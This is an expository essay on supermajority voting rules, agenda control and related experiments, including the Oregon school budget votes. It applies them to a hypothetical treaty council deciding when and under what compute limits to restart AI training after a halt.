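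Relatively few independent states are enough to protect the mean package. Suppose three equal blocs hold 90 percent of the votes and the other 10 percent are spread symmetrically around the mean. A small change that suits two blocs then wins their 60 percent plus nearly half of the independents, or almost 65 percent, which is enough to pass under a 64 percent rule. If the blocs hold only 80 percent of the votes, the same change wins at most 63.3 percent and fails.

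A deep gap between members does not cause voting cycles if there are only two camps. If half of a council wants one cautious package and the other half wants one eager package, nobody is in the middle, but the votes cannot cycle because two points always lie on a straight line. The risk of cycling is greater with three groups that want different things, even if they are closer together.

A small council is also a problem because the theorem assumes a smooth density of voters. Suppose 15 states' ideal points were drawn at random from a suitable density, with 57.8 percent of it on one side of a particular plane. The share of states on that side would typically differ from 57.8 percent by about 13 percentage points, compared with under 4 points for 190 states. A proposer who knows the actual ideal points can also look for the plane that splits them most unevenly.

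Simulations can make supermajority rules look safer than they are. MacIver's *How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?* examines a claim by the economists Yves Balasko and Hervé Crès that cycles are a mere curiosity above about 53 percent. MacIver generated random electorates that ranked three candidates, with every possible mix of rankings equally likely. About 6 percent had a cycle under simple majority rule, and about a quarter of those still had one at 54 percent. The threshold had to reach 59 percent before fewer than one electorate in a thousand had a cycle.

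MacIver added, with some irony, that the figures may not hold if voters are not distributed this way or if somebody chooses the candidates to manipulate the electorate. Both exceptions matter for resumption packages, because states form alliances and an agenda setter who benefits from a cycle can write packages that produce one.

### A threshold that works for any preferences

Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, had already found the threshold that guarantees an unbeaten package however voters' preferences are distributed. Voters need not judge packages by distance, but their preferences must be convex, meaning that a voter who prefers two packages to a third also prefers any compromise between the two to the third. With d dimensions, the threshold must be more than d/(d+1) of the votes, which is more than 50 percent for one dimension, 66.7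 percent for two and 75 percent for three. If a council split safety conditions into inspections, security standards and model tests, it would have five dimensions and need more than 83.3 percent.

A fourth equal bloc shows why 75 percent itself is not enough. Suppose this bloc wants no change, so its ideal point is the halt, (0, 0, 0). The four blocs' ideal points form a pyramid with four triangular faces, each with three ideal points at its corners. No package lies on all four faces, so the council can always pick a face that the current package is not on and move straight to the nearest point on that face's plane. That point is closer to all three of the face's ideal points.

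Starting from the halt, for example, the Compute, Safety and Early blocs would vote for (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The Compute, Safety and Halt blocs would then vote to replace that with (⅓, ⅓, 0), which delays the restart. Each change has exactly 75 percent of the votes, and another such change is always available.

Greenberg also found the threshold that prevents cycles when voters may rank a fixed list of packages in any order. With T packages, it must be more than (T − 1)/T of the votes, which means more than two-thirds for a shortlist of three and more than 90 percent for a shortlist of ten. MacIver gives an example in which ten equal groups rank ten packages in the same circular order, but each group starts from a different package. Every package then loses to the one before it by nine groups to one. Because the required share rises with the number of packages, no fixed threshold short of unanimity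 can rule out cycles for every list.

### What 10, 11 or 12 votes out of 15 guarantee

For a council of a known size, the Nakamura number gives the same information in whole votes. Kenjiro Nakamura defined it as the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member common to all of them, where a winning coalition is any group with enough votes to pass a proposal. If 10 of 15 members must agree, a winning coalition can leave out five members. Three such coalitions can each leave out a different five, so no member belongs to all three and the Nakamura number is 3. The number rises to 5 if 12 members must agree, because each coalition can then leave out only three.

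According to *Existence of a multicameral core* (Humphreys 2007), if the Nakamura number is N, an unbeaten package exists with up to N − 2 dimensions under weak conditions on preferences. With more dimensions, some preferences produce cycles.

| Votes needed out of 15 | Share of votes | Members a winning coalition can leave out | Nakamura number | Dimensions with a guaranteed unbeaten package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
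| 8 | 53.3% | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 66.7% | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 11 | 73.3% | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 12 | 80.0% | 3 | 5 | 3 |

In the worst case, then, a 15-member council that needs 10 votes is no better protected against cycles than one that needs eight, even though 10 votes are more than 64 percent. Three blocs of five states are enough to produce a cycle. If the council needs 11 votes, three blocs of four states and one of three can produce a cycle when packages vary on three dimensions, because any three of the blocs have at least 11 votes. With three dimensions, the council must require at least 12 votes to guarantee an unbeaten package.

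Schofield (1983) showed in *The Geometry of Voting* that above such a limit, which he called the stability dimension, some sets of preferences produce cycles among packages that are close together and leave no package unbeaten. This remains true if all the preferences change slightly.

A higher threshold can also make an unbeaten package more robust. *The Core and the Stability of Group Choice in Spatial Voting Games*, by Schofield, Grofman and Feld, gives conditions under which an unbeaten package still exists after voters' ideal points shift slightly. In the earlier five-state example, a small shift unseated the middle package. That package would have survived if the council had required four votes, because at most three states could have agreed on any replacement.

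A treaty could also require a majority in each of several groups of states, such as those with frontier developers, those with large data centres and those with neither. Humphreys found that this can help, although the Nakamura number usually stays at 3. If the members of each group want similar things and the groups differ from one another, an unbeaten package can exist when there are at least as many groups as dimensions.

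With m groups, there is almost never an unbeaten package if the number of dimensions exceeds (4m − 2)/3. With three dimensions, two groups are therefore almost never enough for an unbeaten package to exist, but three might be. This assumes straight-line distances, an odd number of members in each group and at least some disagreement within groups.

### Stability without a higher threshold

States may leave a package alone even when a majority prefers something else. In *Political Design Meets Policy Complexity*, Pongou and Tondji (2020) looked for the lowest voting threshold that guarantees a stable policy when whoever chooses the rule doesn't know the voters' preferences. With only one vote between the existing policy and a rival, the threshold has to rise with the number of options or dimensions. It can be lower if voters can amend proposals and look ahead to the result. Simple majority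 rule is then enough for any number of options or dimensions, as long as voters are never indifferent between two policies.

Looking ahead can keep the three blocs from replacing a package. Suppose P is in force. The Safety and Early blocs prefer Q and have the votes to adopt it. But the Compute and Early blocs could then replace Q with R, which the Safety bloc likes less than P. If the Safety bloc expects this, it may prefer to keep P. Blocs could keep Q or R for similar reasons, so the package that passes first has an advantage. A chair who promised to close the session after adopting Q would remove the Safety bloc's reason to keep P.

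Crès and Tvede rely instead on voters' reluctance to change. In one version of their model, considering alternatives takes effort, so voters support only those that are clearly nearer to what they want. The required improvement depends on the number of dimensions and voters. In the three-bloc example, replacing the equal compromise with the best proposal for any two blocs, such as (0.5, 0.5, 0), reduces each one's distance to its ideal outcome from 0.82 to 0.71, or by about 13.4 percent. If every bloc insisted on a larger improvement, no proposal would beat the compromise by simple majority.

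The mean package can survive with less reluctance when there are more voters. Crès and Tvede simulated voters with ideal points scattered at random around a circle. Their average results imply that the mean package would survive among 50 voters if they insisted on an improvement of about 5 percent, and among 300 voters if they insisted on about 1 percent. The experiments they cite show that individuals often have incomplete or inconsistent preferences. Governments should be surer of theirs because they have analysts to compare packages, but they may have to take a new treaty text back to their national parliaments, which gives them a reason to ignore small improvements.

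### Nobody has to propose the mean package

The mean package might not reach the ballot, just as the median limit might not in the one-dimensional example. The mean voter is an average, so there may be no government that wants this package and no delegation with a reason to propose it. A secretariat could calculate the average if states reported their ideal points, but they would have a reason to exaggerate. In a council of 15, a state that overstated its compute score by 0.3 would raise the average by 0.02.

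### More votes protect more packages

As the council of five showed, a higher threshold also leaves more packages unbeaten. *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (2012), a study of voting weights in bodies such as the Council of the European Union, points out that supermajority rules typically leave whole intervals of policies unbeaten. It gives a strategic agenda setter from outside the assembly as one reason to focus on the ends of the interval.

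Suppose 15 states disagree only about the compute limit, and the existing limit is 1. Four states want to keep it, and the others want 2, 3, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 50, 80 and 100. Their preferences are single-peaked. The range of unbeaten limits grows quickly with the number of votes needed:

| Votes needed out of 15 | Unbeaten limits | States' favourites in that range |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 only | 1 |
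| 10 | 3 to 20 | 5 |
| 11 | 2 to 30 | 7 |
| 12 | 1 to 40 | 9 |

Mahajan, Pongou and Tondji (2021), in *Supermajority Politics*, give a formula for the last column. If a proposal needs k votes out of n, at most 2k − n favourites can be unbeaten. They found that this result still holds when voters look ahead through a long series of amendments. They observe that two societies with the same voters and the same rule can therefore settle on different policies, and that the possible difference grows with the threshold.

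With a 12-vote threshold, the range includes 1, which is the halt. The eleven states that want a higher limit are one vote short, so the four that want no change can block every package indefinitely. But a 15-member council needs a 12-vote threshold to guarantee that some package is unbeaten when packages have three dimensions. Under that threshold, any four states that like the default best can keep it in place, whether it is the halt or unrestricted training.

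## A flying club and laboratory committees: experiments on agenda power

The theorems show what an agenda setter could achieve if voters behaved in a certain way. Experiments can test whether people do behave that way, and one of the earliest took place outside the laboratory. In the 1970s, Michael Levine and Charles Plott belonged to a large flying club that was choosing a new fleet. Plott was the economist who had worked out when an unbeaten package can exist. The fleet was also a package, because the members had to choose how many aircraft of each kind to have.

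Levine and Plott recalled in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) that talks before the flying club's meeting had narrowed the choice from hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred. Members disagreed strongly about the remaining options, and they were to meet once and decide by majority vote. The club asked Levine and Plott to devise an orderly procedure. According to Palfrey's *Experiments in Political Economy* (2014), the two pieced together the other members' preferences from earlier meetings and personal acquaintance, then wrote an agenda meant to produce the fleet they themselves liked best.

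The club chose that fleet, even though another would have beaten it and every other option in head-to-head votes. Levine and Plott later sent members a questionnaire to learn more about their preferences. Because one meeting couldn't show whether the club would have picked the same fleet under a different agenda, Levine and Plott then ran laboratory experiments.

### How an agenda can defeat the most popular option

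A group choosing among a few hundred options can't vote on every pair. It has to vote on broader questions, each of which keeps some options and discards the rest. Suppose five states are considering four resumption packages. Package A restarts training this year under a low limit with inspectors, and it would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote. Package E also restarts training this year, but with no limit and no inspectors, and all five states rank it last. Package B restarts training in two years, and Package C in five.

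If the chair first asks "this year or later?", states that are worried about option E may vote for "later" and so eliminate option A. Their worry is unfounded, because A would beat E in the next vote.

Plott and Levine assumed that voters facing such a question use one of three rules of thumb. Some compare the best option on each side, some the worst, and some the average. In the example, the states that compare the worst options defeat A. A designer who knows roughly how many voters use each rule can predict an agenda's outcome and choose the agenda accordingly.

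The experimenters ran pilot committees to estimate those numbers, then tested the model on committees of 21 people choosing among five options. They paid each member according to which option won. Option A would have beaten all the others, E would have lost to all of them, and B, C and D formed a cycle. Members could discuss the options, but they could not reveal exact payoffs, make threats or promise side payments. One agenda began with a vote between "A or B" and "C, D or E".

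The model predicted that A would lose under most of the agendas, and by Palfrey's account it was generally right for all but one. In the exception, the committee chose A. This was the only committee that the experimenters had allowed to take a straw vote on the later questions, so its members could see where each answer would lead.

Four decades later, Plott and Merlob (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, steered groups of ten in another way. Each group had to choose one of fifteen options. An administrator who knew something about the members' preferences divided them into two subcommittees and gave each a chair, a default and a list of options. The whole group then voted between the subcommittees' choices. To get a target option chosen, the administrator needs one subcommittee that will pick it and another whose pick will lose to it. The target tended to win, and participants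 thought the procedure was fair, but they did not know the administrator's goal and the subcommittees could not coordinate. A treaty secretariat that set up working groups on a restart would have similar tools, though delegations from the same government would talk to each other across groups.

### When voters learn to look ahead

The economists Catherine Eckel and Charles Holt tested a voting cycle like the one among the three blocs. Nine people, in three groups of three, voted first between A and C and then between the winner and B. If everyone votes for the option they prefer at each step, A beats C and then loses to B. The group that likes A best and B least can prevent B from winning by voting for C in the first vote, because C would then beat B.

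Eckel and Holt ran eight sessions of ten rounds each. Palfrey reports that in the first round, none of the 24 people who could have gained by voting this way did so. In five sessions, members kept the same preferences from round to round until the committee reached C. All ten stretches of at least two such rounds ended with C, even when members knew only their own preferences. When the experimenters reshuffled preferences every round, committees reached C only if everybody's preferences were public.

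People don't always look ahead when they vote, even if they know how the others will vote. In an earlier experiment, Roberta Herzberg and Rick Wilson put one person on a committee with four computer programs and explained how the programs would vote. With agendas of three, five and seven votes, the committees still reached the outcome of simple step-by-step voting more often than the outcome of looking ahead. The participants voted for money only once, after some unpaid practice.

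A chair's control over the order of votes should therefore weaken as members gain experience, though how much may depend on the type of agenda. In *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987), Peter Ordeshook and Thomas Schwartz objected that the literature on agenda setters had considered only *amendment agendas*, in which members vote between two proposals and the winner faces the next. Many real agendas, notably in the US Congress, are of other types. They argued that when these other types are available, the agenda has more influence, even if everyone votes strategically.

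The invented council of three blocs shows how this can happen. Suppose it considers the four options from the earlier chain of votes: the equal compromise M (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), N (0.5, 0.5, 0), K (0.8, 0, 0.2) and the halt. M loses to N, N loses to K, and K loses to the halt, but M beats both K and the halt.

In an amendment agenda that takes the options in the order halt, K, N, M, the final vote is always between M and the option that survived the earlier votes. Only N can beat M, so if N loses the previous vote, M wins. The Compute and Safety blocs therefore vote for N in that earlier vote, and N goes on to win.

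Now suppose the chair takes up the same options in the same order but asks the council to accept or drop each in turn. The council first votes on whether to keep the halt. If it drops the halt, it votes on K, and if it drops K too, it chooses between N and M. The blocs can see that N would win that last vote, that K would therefore pass before it, and that dropping the halt would lead to K. The Safety and Early blocs like K even less than the halt, so they vote to keep the halt, although all three blocs prefer M to it.

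The blocs end up there because they look ahead. If the blocs looked ahead, no amendment agenda with these four options could end with the halt, because M beats both the halt and the only package that the halt can beat. A treaty that lets a chair choose the type of agenda therefore gives the chair more power than one that lets the chair choose only the order.

*Agendas in legislative decision-making* (2021) works out what strategic voters will choose under a broad class of agendas with features common in practice. The class excludes some agendas, including those with procedural questions and those the US Congress sometimes uses to consider a bill and a substitute bill in parallel.

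### Committees in which anyone may propose

For *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978), Morris Fiorina and Plott ran experiments with no agenda setter. Each of 65 five-member committees had to choose a point on a blackboard marked with a grid. The grid's two directions could have stood for issues such as defence spending and tax rates, but the experimenters left them unnamed. Each member had an ideal point and received less money the further the committee's choice was from it. Every member would earn little if the committee stayed at the starting point. Any member could propose another point, which replaced the current one if a majority agreed, and the session ended when a majority voted to adjourn.

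The first two series each had an unbeaten point. Only 7 of 40 committees in one series and 3 of 10 in the other chose it exactly, but most came close. In the smaller series, the unbeaten point was (61, 69) and the average choice was (60, 72). Of the 16 theories that Fiorina and Plott compared, the core was the most accurate.

For the third series, the experimenters moved one member's ideal point slightly, so that for any point on the blackboard, a majority preferred some other point. McKelvey's theorem implies that a chain of majority votes could then have led almost anywhere on the blackboard. The outcomes still clustered, with less than half the variance of those from the low-paid committees in the first series.

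This is less puzzling given that nobody controlled the agenda and any member could propose a move back to the middle. The shift was also small, so the yolk was small, which limited how far one vote could move the outcome outward.

Members may also ignore small gains. Stephen Salant and Eban Goodstein assumed that people vote for a change only if it improves their payoff by more than some minimum amount. They estimated this minimum from their own experiment, and Palfrey reports that it also fit the results of earlier experiments well, including Fiorina and Plott's. It would also explain why outcomes were more scattered when the pay was low, since fewer changes would then improve members' payoffs enough to win their votes.

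People may reject even a clear gain if they expect it to lead to further changes. Herzberg and Wilson charged every member a fee whenever a proposal passed. Some members seem to have voted against improvements for fear of paying for later ones, and a few committees never left the bad starting point.

The rule for closing the session also mattered. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, a proposal won as soon as it beat five rivals. If Fiorina and Plott had used that rule, and members had behaved the same way, 17 of the 40 committees in the first series would have reached a different result. A chair who could declare the matter settled after a few votes would have a good deal of influence even without the right to propose.

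The core doesn't always predict well. Cheryl Eavey and Gary Miller gave committees a choice between an unbeaten option and a fairer one, and the fair option won 8 times out of 10. Salant and Goodstein's minimum can explain that result without assuming that members cared about fairness, because both options pass their test. Richard McKelvey and Ordeshook likewise concluded in *Experiments on the Core* (1981) that a committee's choice depends on more than whether a core exists.

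*Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016) raises a more serious difficulty for a restart council, which might meet for years. The experiment reused two of Fiorina and Plott's sets of preferences but had the same committees decide repeatedly. Their choices drifted away from the unbeaten point over time. Removing that point made no noticeable difference, just as in 1978.

### What the right to propose is worth

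Kormendi and Plott (1980), in *Committee Decisions under Alternative Procedural Rules*, gave one member of a five-person committee that right, along with the power to block other members' proposals, so any change needed this member's consent. In theory, this extends the core from a single point to a line between that point and the privileged member's ideal point. They tried two different members in the role, and the outcomes fitted the new core closely in both cases. They created preferences without money, and their ordinary majority committees behaved much like paid ones.

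Eavey and Miller compared committees in which the agenda setter could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, could try again after a defeat, or had no special power. Setters with either power moved the outcome in their own favour, but by less than theory predicts, because they offered the others more than the minimum. Being able to try again made no difference. Members could haggle at length, which may have helped them hold out for better terms.

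Controlling only the order of votes can give a chair much less power. In *Agenda control as a cheap talk game*, Casella (2011) studied committees that voted on a series of separate yes-or-no proposals, with one bonus vote for each member to use on any of them, and found that the chair's control of the order did not matter. Unlike rival resumption packages, these proposals could not eliminate one another.

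David Baron and John Ferejohn's bargaining game, devised in the 1980s, can be used to calculate how much the right to propose is worth. Five members divide a sum of money, and one of them is chosen at random to propose a division. If the proposal fails, the sum shrinks by a fifth and a proposer is again chosen at random. Before each draw, every member expects an average of 20 percent of the remaining sum, which after one failure is 16 percent of the original. An offer of 16 percent is therefore just enough to win a member's vote. Under a closed rule with a three-vote threshold, the proposer offers two other members 16 percent each and keeps 68 percent.

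Under the open rule that Guillaume Fréchette and colleagues tested, a second randomly chosen member could either call a vote on the proposal or offer a substitute. The proposer then has to treat partners better, because one of them may be that second member. The same arithmetic gives the figures for higher thresholds:

| Rule | Votes needed out of 5 | Proposer's predicted share | Share of each partner |
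|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 3 | 68% | 16% |
| Open | 3 | 52% | 24% |
| Closed | 4 | 52% | 16% |
| Closed | 5 | 36% | 16% |

In this game, opening the proposal to amendment hurts the proposer as much as raising the threshold by one vote. If delay carried no penalty, the proposer would have to give a member a 20 percent share to win a vote, and would have no advantage at all under unanimity. In the earlier vote on compute limits, by contrast, a higher threshold protected whatever passed first. The proposer there needed only to offer something better than the halt, whereas here a member who votes no can hope to make the next proposal.

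Fréchette and colleagues' committees played the game 15 times. Proposers took more than their partners under both the closed and open rules, though less than predicted. At first they asked for about the same share under either rule. With experience they asked for more under the closed rule and less under the open one. The open rule also caused considerable delay.

Another of their experiments compared the effects of voting weight and the right to propose. Two parties had five votes each and a third had one, so any two could form a majority. One view holds that coalition partners divide the money in proportion to their votes, so a large party would get five-sixths in a coalition with the small one. Under Baron and Ferejohn's theory, the proposer gets two-thirds, even if it is the small party. The results did not match that theory exactly, but Palfrey writes that they were far from the proportional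 split.

Marco Battaglini and colleagues varied the voting threshold in an experiment. Groups of five needed one, three or all five votes to divide a budget between a lasting public good and payments to individual members. If a proposal failed, the members shared the budget equally and nothing went to the public good. Their model predicts too little investment under every rule, but a smaller shortfall as the threshold rises, because a proposer who needs more votes has to please more members. Under unanimity, it predicts that the public good eventually reaches the best level, but too slowly. These predictions assume that everyone gains from the public good, which would not hold for a restart if some states regarded any rise in compute as a loss.

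### From paid volunteers to governments

Governments differ from these committees in ways that could weaken an agenda setter. They have analysts to work through a sequence of votes. They also usually know a lot about one another's positions, so they more closely resemble the committee that took a straw vote than the 20 or so strangers who knew only their own payoffs. They can offer aid in return for a vote or threaten to leave the treaty, which are the kinds of actions the experimenters forbade. Size is a smaller worry, since Plott obtained the same clustering with committees of 23 to 45 people.

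Fiorina and Plott thought the general complaint that laboratories are artificial deserved a serious answer. They wrote that the only convincing answer would be laboratory findings that proved useful outside the laboratory, and they admitted that social science had not yet reached that point.

The better defence of experiments is that they provide information that records of real votes cannot. Experimenters assign the preferences, so they know in advance which package, if any, is unbeaten. They can also change the rules while keeping everything else the same.

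Fréchette and colleagues ran laboratory committees under two different bargaining procedures, so they knew which procedure had produced which results. When they analysed the results with the statistical methods that other researchers use on real coalition governments, the methods could not distinguish the two procedures.

The experiments also suggest that being well informed would help governments resist some kinds of agenda power but not others. Tricks that rely on members not knowing where a vote will lead became weaker after a straw vote or a few rounds of practice. Governments might have neither before the first vote to end a halt, but a treaty could require a straw vote on every question before the binding votes. The advantage of proposing under a closed rule grew with practice, and a straw vote would not remove it, because members who see exactly what the proposer is doing can still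 only accept or reject the proposal.

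## Oregon school budgets: an offer that voters can only accept or reject

In Oregon in the 1970s, a school board that wanted to spend more than a fixed legal amount needed local voters' approval every year. Only the board could put a budget on the ballot, and voters could only accept or reject it. If they rejected every budget the board offered that year, the district could spend only the legal amount. In many districts this was too little to run the schools, and some schools closed for several months.

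The legal amount was therefore the default. State law took a base tied to what the district had spent in 1916 and let it grow by 6 percent a year, so each dollar of the base had grown to about $25 by 1971. Districts with little or no base had defaults near zero, regardless of what their schools now cost. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, saw that these historical defaults could test a theory about agenda setters, because they varied widely between districts and no school board could change its own.

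### Why a worse default lets the setter ask for more

The model has one vote and one agenda setter, who knows what voters want and prefers the largest possible budget. Each voter has single-peaked preferences and votes yes if the proposal is at least as good as the default. The setter therefore proposes the largest budget that half the voters will accept.

Suppose the median voter wants to spend $1,000 per student and dislikes overspending as much as underspending. If the default is $800, this voter will accept anything up to $1,200. If the default is $400, the voter will accept up to $1,600, because $1,600 is as far from $1,000 as $400 is. The largest budget that can pass is twice the median voter's ideal, minus the default. If the default is $1,000 or more, no larger budget can win, and the board does best to hold no vote.

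The same thing happens when preferences are not symmetrical. If a proposed budget is larger than either of two defaults, a voter who prefers it to the higher default must want to spend more than that default, and so likes the lower default even less. Lowering the default therefore never loses the proposal any votes, and it may gain some.

Romer and Rosenthal also imagined a highway department that asks voters to pay for a new bridge to replace an old one. The worse the old bridge, the more the department can get voters to spend on the new one, even though the best size for a new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win approval for a design so expensive that every voter would prefer a cheaper one. A department that wants a big bridge, but not the biggest it could get approved, would propose the size it prefers.

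### What the school votes showed

Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, analysed the budgets and votes of 111 Oregon districts for the 1971–72 school year. They estimated what a typical household would want to spend, given its income, its share of the tax bill and the number of children per family. They then measured how much the default changed the board's proposal. They estimated that schools could not stay open with a default below $211 per student. Boards with defaults just below that level proposed 14.3 percent more than boards with defaults just above it. The standard error implies a range of roughly 4 to 25 percent.

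The votes depended on what voters believed would happen if a budget failed. Oregon districts also received state aid averaging $229 per student, which they would have kept after a failed vote, but voters behaved almost as if this money did not exist. Had they counted it, nearly every district would have been above the line, and the threat of closed schools would have been much weaker. *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information* (Banks 1990) studies the case in which only the setter knows for certain what will follow a rejection, so voters have to use the proposal itself as a clue to what would happen. A treaty secretariat might be in a similar position if it knew better than most members whether a failed vote would lead a large state to leave the halt.

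Above the $211 line, the results fit the simple model less well. Spending there rose by about 1.8 percent for every 10 percent increase in the default, whereas the model predicts that spending falls as the default rises, as long as the default is below what the median voter wants. In *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), Romer and Rosenthal had extended the model to setters who cannot predict turnout, and in that version spending could rise or fall. The Oregon data are therefore better evidence that a threat of closure works than that boards set budgets as the simple model predicts.

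Two later studies reduce the worry that districts with low defaults happened to value schooling more. Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, used Oregon votes from 1981 to 1986 and found that large districts relied on low defaults to get more spending than the median voter wanted. A better test came from 1987 to 1990, when an Oregon "safety net" raised each district's default to at least the previous year's spending, not adjusted for inflation. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter*, found that the safety net sharply limited the boards' ability to use the default as a threat.

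The evidence from New York is harder to interpret. Districts there could fall back on a contingency budget that kept schools running but cut extras such as interschool sports. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, examined 544 of these districts for 1975–76. If a board asks for as much as voters will accept, the vote should be close. First proposals got an average of 49.9 percent of the vote in districts with over 6,000 students and 63.9 percent in those with under 3,000, which suggests that many small boards asked for something closer to what the median voter wanted. But Romer, Rosenthal and Munley concluded that the main reason for the difference was probably that voters in large districts disagreed more, so a close vote alone does not show that a board asked for as much as voters would accept.

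### A vote on the compute limit alone

A restart council could face the same kind of offer. Suppose it has already settled the safety conditions and timetable, and a secretariat may propose one compute limit, which states can only accept or reject. On a scale where each additional point doubles the permitted compute, the halt is at 0 and the states' ideal limits are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Each state prefers whichever of two limits is nearer its ideal.

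If the secretariat proposes a limit of *x*, the states whose ideal limits are above *x*/2 vote yes, because they are nearer to *x* than to 0. They make up 1 − *x*/20 of the council. The proposal passes if this share is at least the threshold, *q*, so the highest limit that can pass is:

*x* = 20(1 − *q*)

At a threshold of one half, an eager setter who wants as much compute as possible can win approval for a limit of 10, twice the median state's ideal of 5. If the rule requires more than half, the setter must propose slightly less than 10. A cautious setter whose favourite limit is 3 proposes 3, which 85 percent of the states prefer to the halt.

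| Threshold | Limit under an eager setter | As a multiple of the halt's limit | Limit under a setter whose favourite is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 1,024 | 3 |
| 64% | 7.2 | 147 | 3 |
| 66.7% | 6.7 | 102 | 3 |
| 75% | 5 | 32 | 3 |
| 85% | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 90% | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Raising the threshold from one half to three quarters cuts the compute limit that the eager setter can get by a factor of 32. It has no effect on the cautious setter, and lowering the threshold doesn't force that setter to offer more. Sixty percent of the states would prefer a limit of 5 to a limit of 3, but the cautious setter never puts 5 on the ballot, and none of those states would rather keep the halt than accept 3. With a single dimension and a single offer, the threshold restricts how high the compute limit can be but doesn't set a minimum.

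Who the setter is also matters less when the threshold is higher. Replacing the cautious setter with the eager one multiplies the permitted compute by 128 under simple majority rule and by 4 under a three-quarters threshold, but doesn't change it at 85 percent. In the council of five, a higher threshold made the first proposal more valuable by protecting it from later ones. Here no later proposal is possible, so a higher threshold only means that the setter must satisfy more states.

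The exact figures depend on the ideal limits being evenly spread. In the council of 15, ideal limits ranged from 1, the existing limit, to 100. If members judge a limit by how many times too high or too low it is, an eager setter who needs eight votes could get a limit of almost 100. With ten votes needed, the most the setter could get is just under 9, because the tenth most eager state wants 3. With eleven it is just under 4, and with twelve nothing can pass, because four states prefer the existing limit.

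School finance offers some evidence that thresholds restrain eager setters. Romer and colleagues used their New York estimates to simulate the effect of requiring more than a simple majority to pass a budget. In the simulation, spending across the state fell by about 5 percent at a threshold of 60 percent and by about 9 percent at two thirds. The effect varied greatly between districts. Spending changed by less than 50 cents a pupil in a district that had passed its budget with 94 percent of the vote, but fell by 28 percent at two thirds in a large district whose proposal had won only 45 percent. This matches the pattern in the table, although that is partly because the simulation assumes that every board would adjust its target in the same way.

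In 2000, California voters lowered the share needed to approve school bonds from two thirds to 55 percent. *Relaxing Electoral Constraints in Local Education Funding* (2022) found that school districts then proposed larger taxes, that the proposals got less support, and that approved spending doubled. In the compute example, the same change in threshold would raise the eager setter's ceiling from 6.7 to 9.

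In *How Political Institutions Shape Education Spending*, Biasi, Lafortune and Schönholzer (2025) fitted an agenda-setter model to 7,511 bond votes in eight states and likewise estimated that California would have invested substantially less under the old rule. They also estimated that pupils' test scores would have grown 19 percent less, so at least some of the extra spending helped pupils. Milyo (2025), commenting on the study, cautioned that approval thresholds rarely change within a state and that few states have the necessary data from before 2000.

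### The power to offer nothing

Suppose the secretariat's favourite limit is 0. It can keep the halt in place by never calling a vote, even though 95 percent of the states would prefer a limit of 1. Political scientists call this power *gatekeeping*. It works at every voting threshold because no proposal comes to a vote.

Some Oregon school boards were gatekeepers against lower spending. Portland's default was so high that its board typically held no vote and spent the default. Romer and colleagues report that Oregon districts without a vote, as a group, spent over 99 percent of their default. A majority in some of these districts may have wanted to spend less, but voters could not put a smaller budget on the ballot.

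Scholars of the US Congress often describe its committees as gatekeepers. In *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* (1987), Shepsle and Weingast objected that such labels describe a committee's power without explaining it. An explanation has to show why the rest of the legislature can't bypass the committee. For a restart council, the treaty would provide that explanation. If it let any ten states bring a limit to a vote themselves, the secretariat could delay a proposal but not block it.

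Requiring the secretariat to make a proposal by a certain date would achieve much less. A secretariat that wanted to keep the halt could propose a limit of 0.1, which almost every state would accept. It could also propose 10 under a three-quarters rule, knowing that only half the states would support it, and then report that the council had rejected a restart. A gatekeeper may also make no proposal for more ordinary reasons, such as the cost of making one. Biasi and colleagues include a cost for every proposal in their model, and the average school district in their data held a bond vote only about once in 12 years.

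These results change if the halt expires unless states renew it. Suppose unrestricted training is equivalent to a limit of 10. A secretariat that wants no limit can now get that outcome by making no proposal, but one that prefers a limit of 3 has to win votes against a default of 10. At a threshold of *q*, the lowest limit it can pass is 20*q* − 10. It can still get 3 at thresholds up to 65 percent, but has to accept 3.3 at two thirds and 5 at three quarters. A high threshold, which restrained an eager secretariat when the halt was the default, now forces a cautious one to allow more compute.

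Romer and Rosenthal also warned about "sunset" laws, under which government programmes lapse unless legislators renew them. Supporters hoped that such laws would cut spending. But if a majority was unwilling to let a programme end, the agency running it could use the threat of expiry to ask for a larger budget. A secretariat could use an expiry date in the same way if most states feared unrestricted training. It could offer them a much lower limit than they wanted, with unrestricted training as the only alternative.

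### When a refused setter may try again

Oregon's school boards could usually hold another vote after losing. Of the 111 districts that Ladha and colleagues studied, 69 passed a budget at the first vote, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and four at the fourth. Most boards hardly changed their budgets after a first defeat, although Romer and Rosenthal's theory of repeated votes predicted that boards would start high, in case turnout was favorable, and then come down. Sixteen boards offered the same budget again, three raised it slightly and 23 cut it, only ten of them by more than 2 percent.

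School boards that resubmitted a defeated budget may have expected different voters to turn out. Ladha and colleagues cite a Michigan district where a budget lost and then passed unchanged, apparently because more women with school-age children voted the second time. In some Oregon districts, the number of no votes fell even though turnout rose substantially, possibly because people changed their minds as school closure came nearer. A restart council would have much the same voters each time, so its secretariat would have to rely on states changing their minds.

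States that expect a second offer might hold out for a better one. Similarly, the economist Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that a monopoly selling a durable good cannot keep its price high, because buyers who expect a price cut will wait for it. *The Coase Conjecture and Agreement Rules in Policy Bargaining* (Evdokimov, 2022) shows that this reasoning can fail in bargaining over policy. Unlike a buyer, who always wants a lower price, a state that wants some increase in compute may find the second offer too small.

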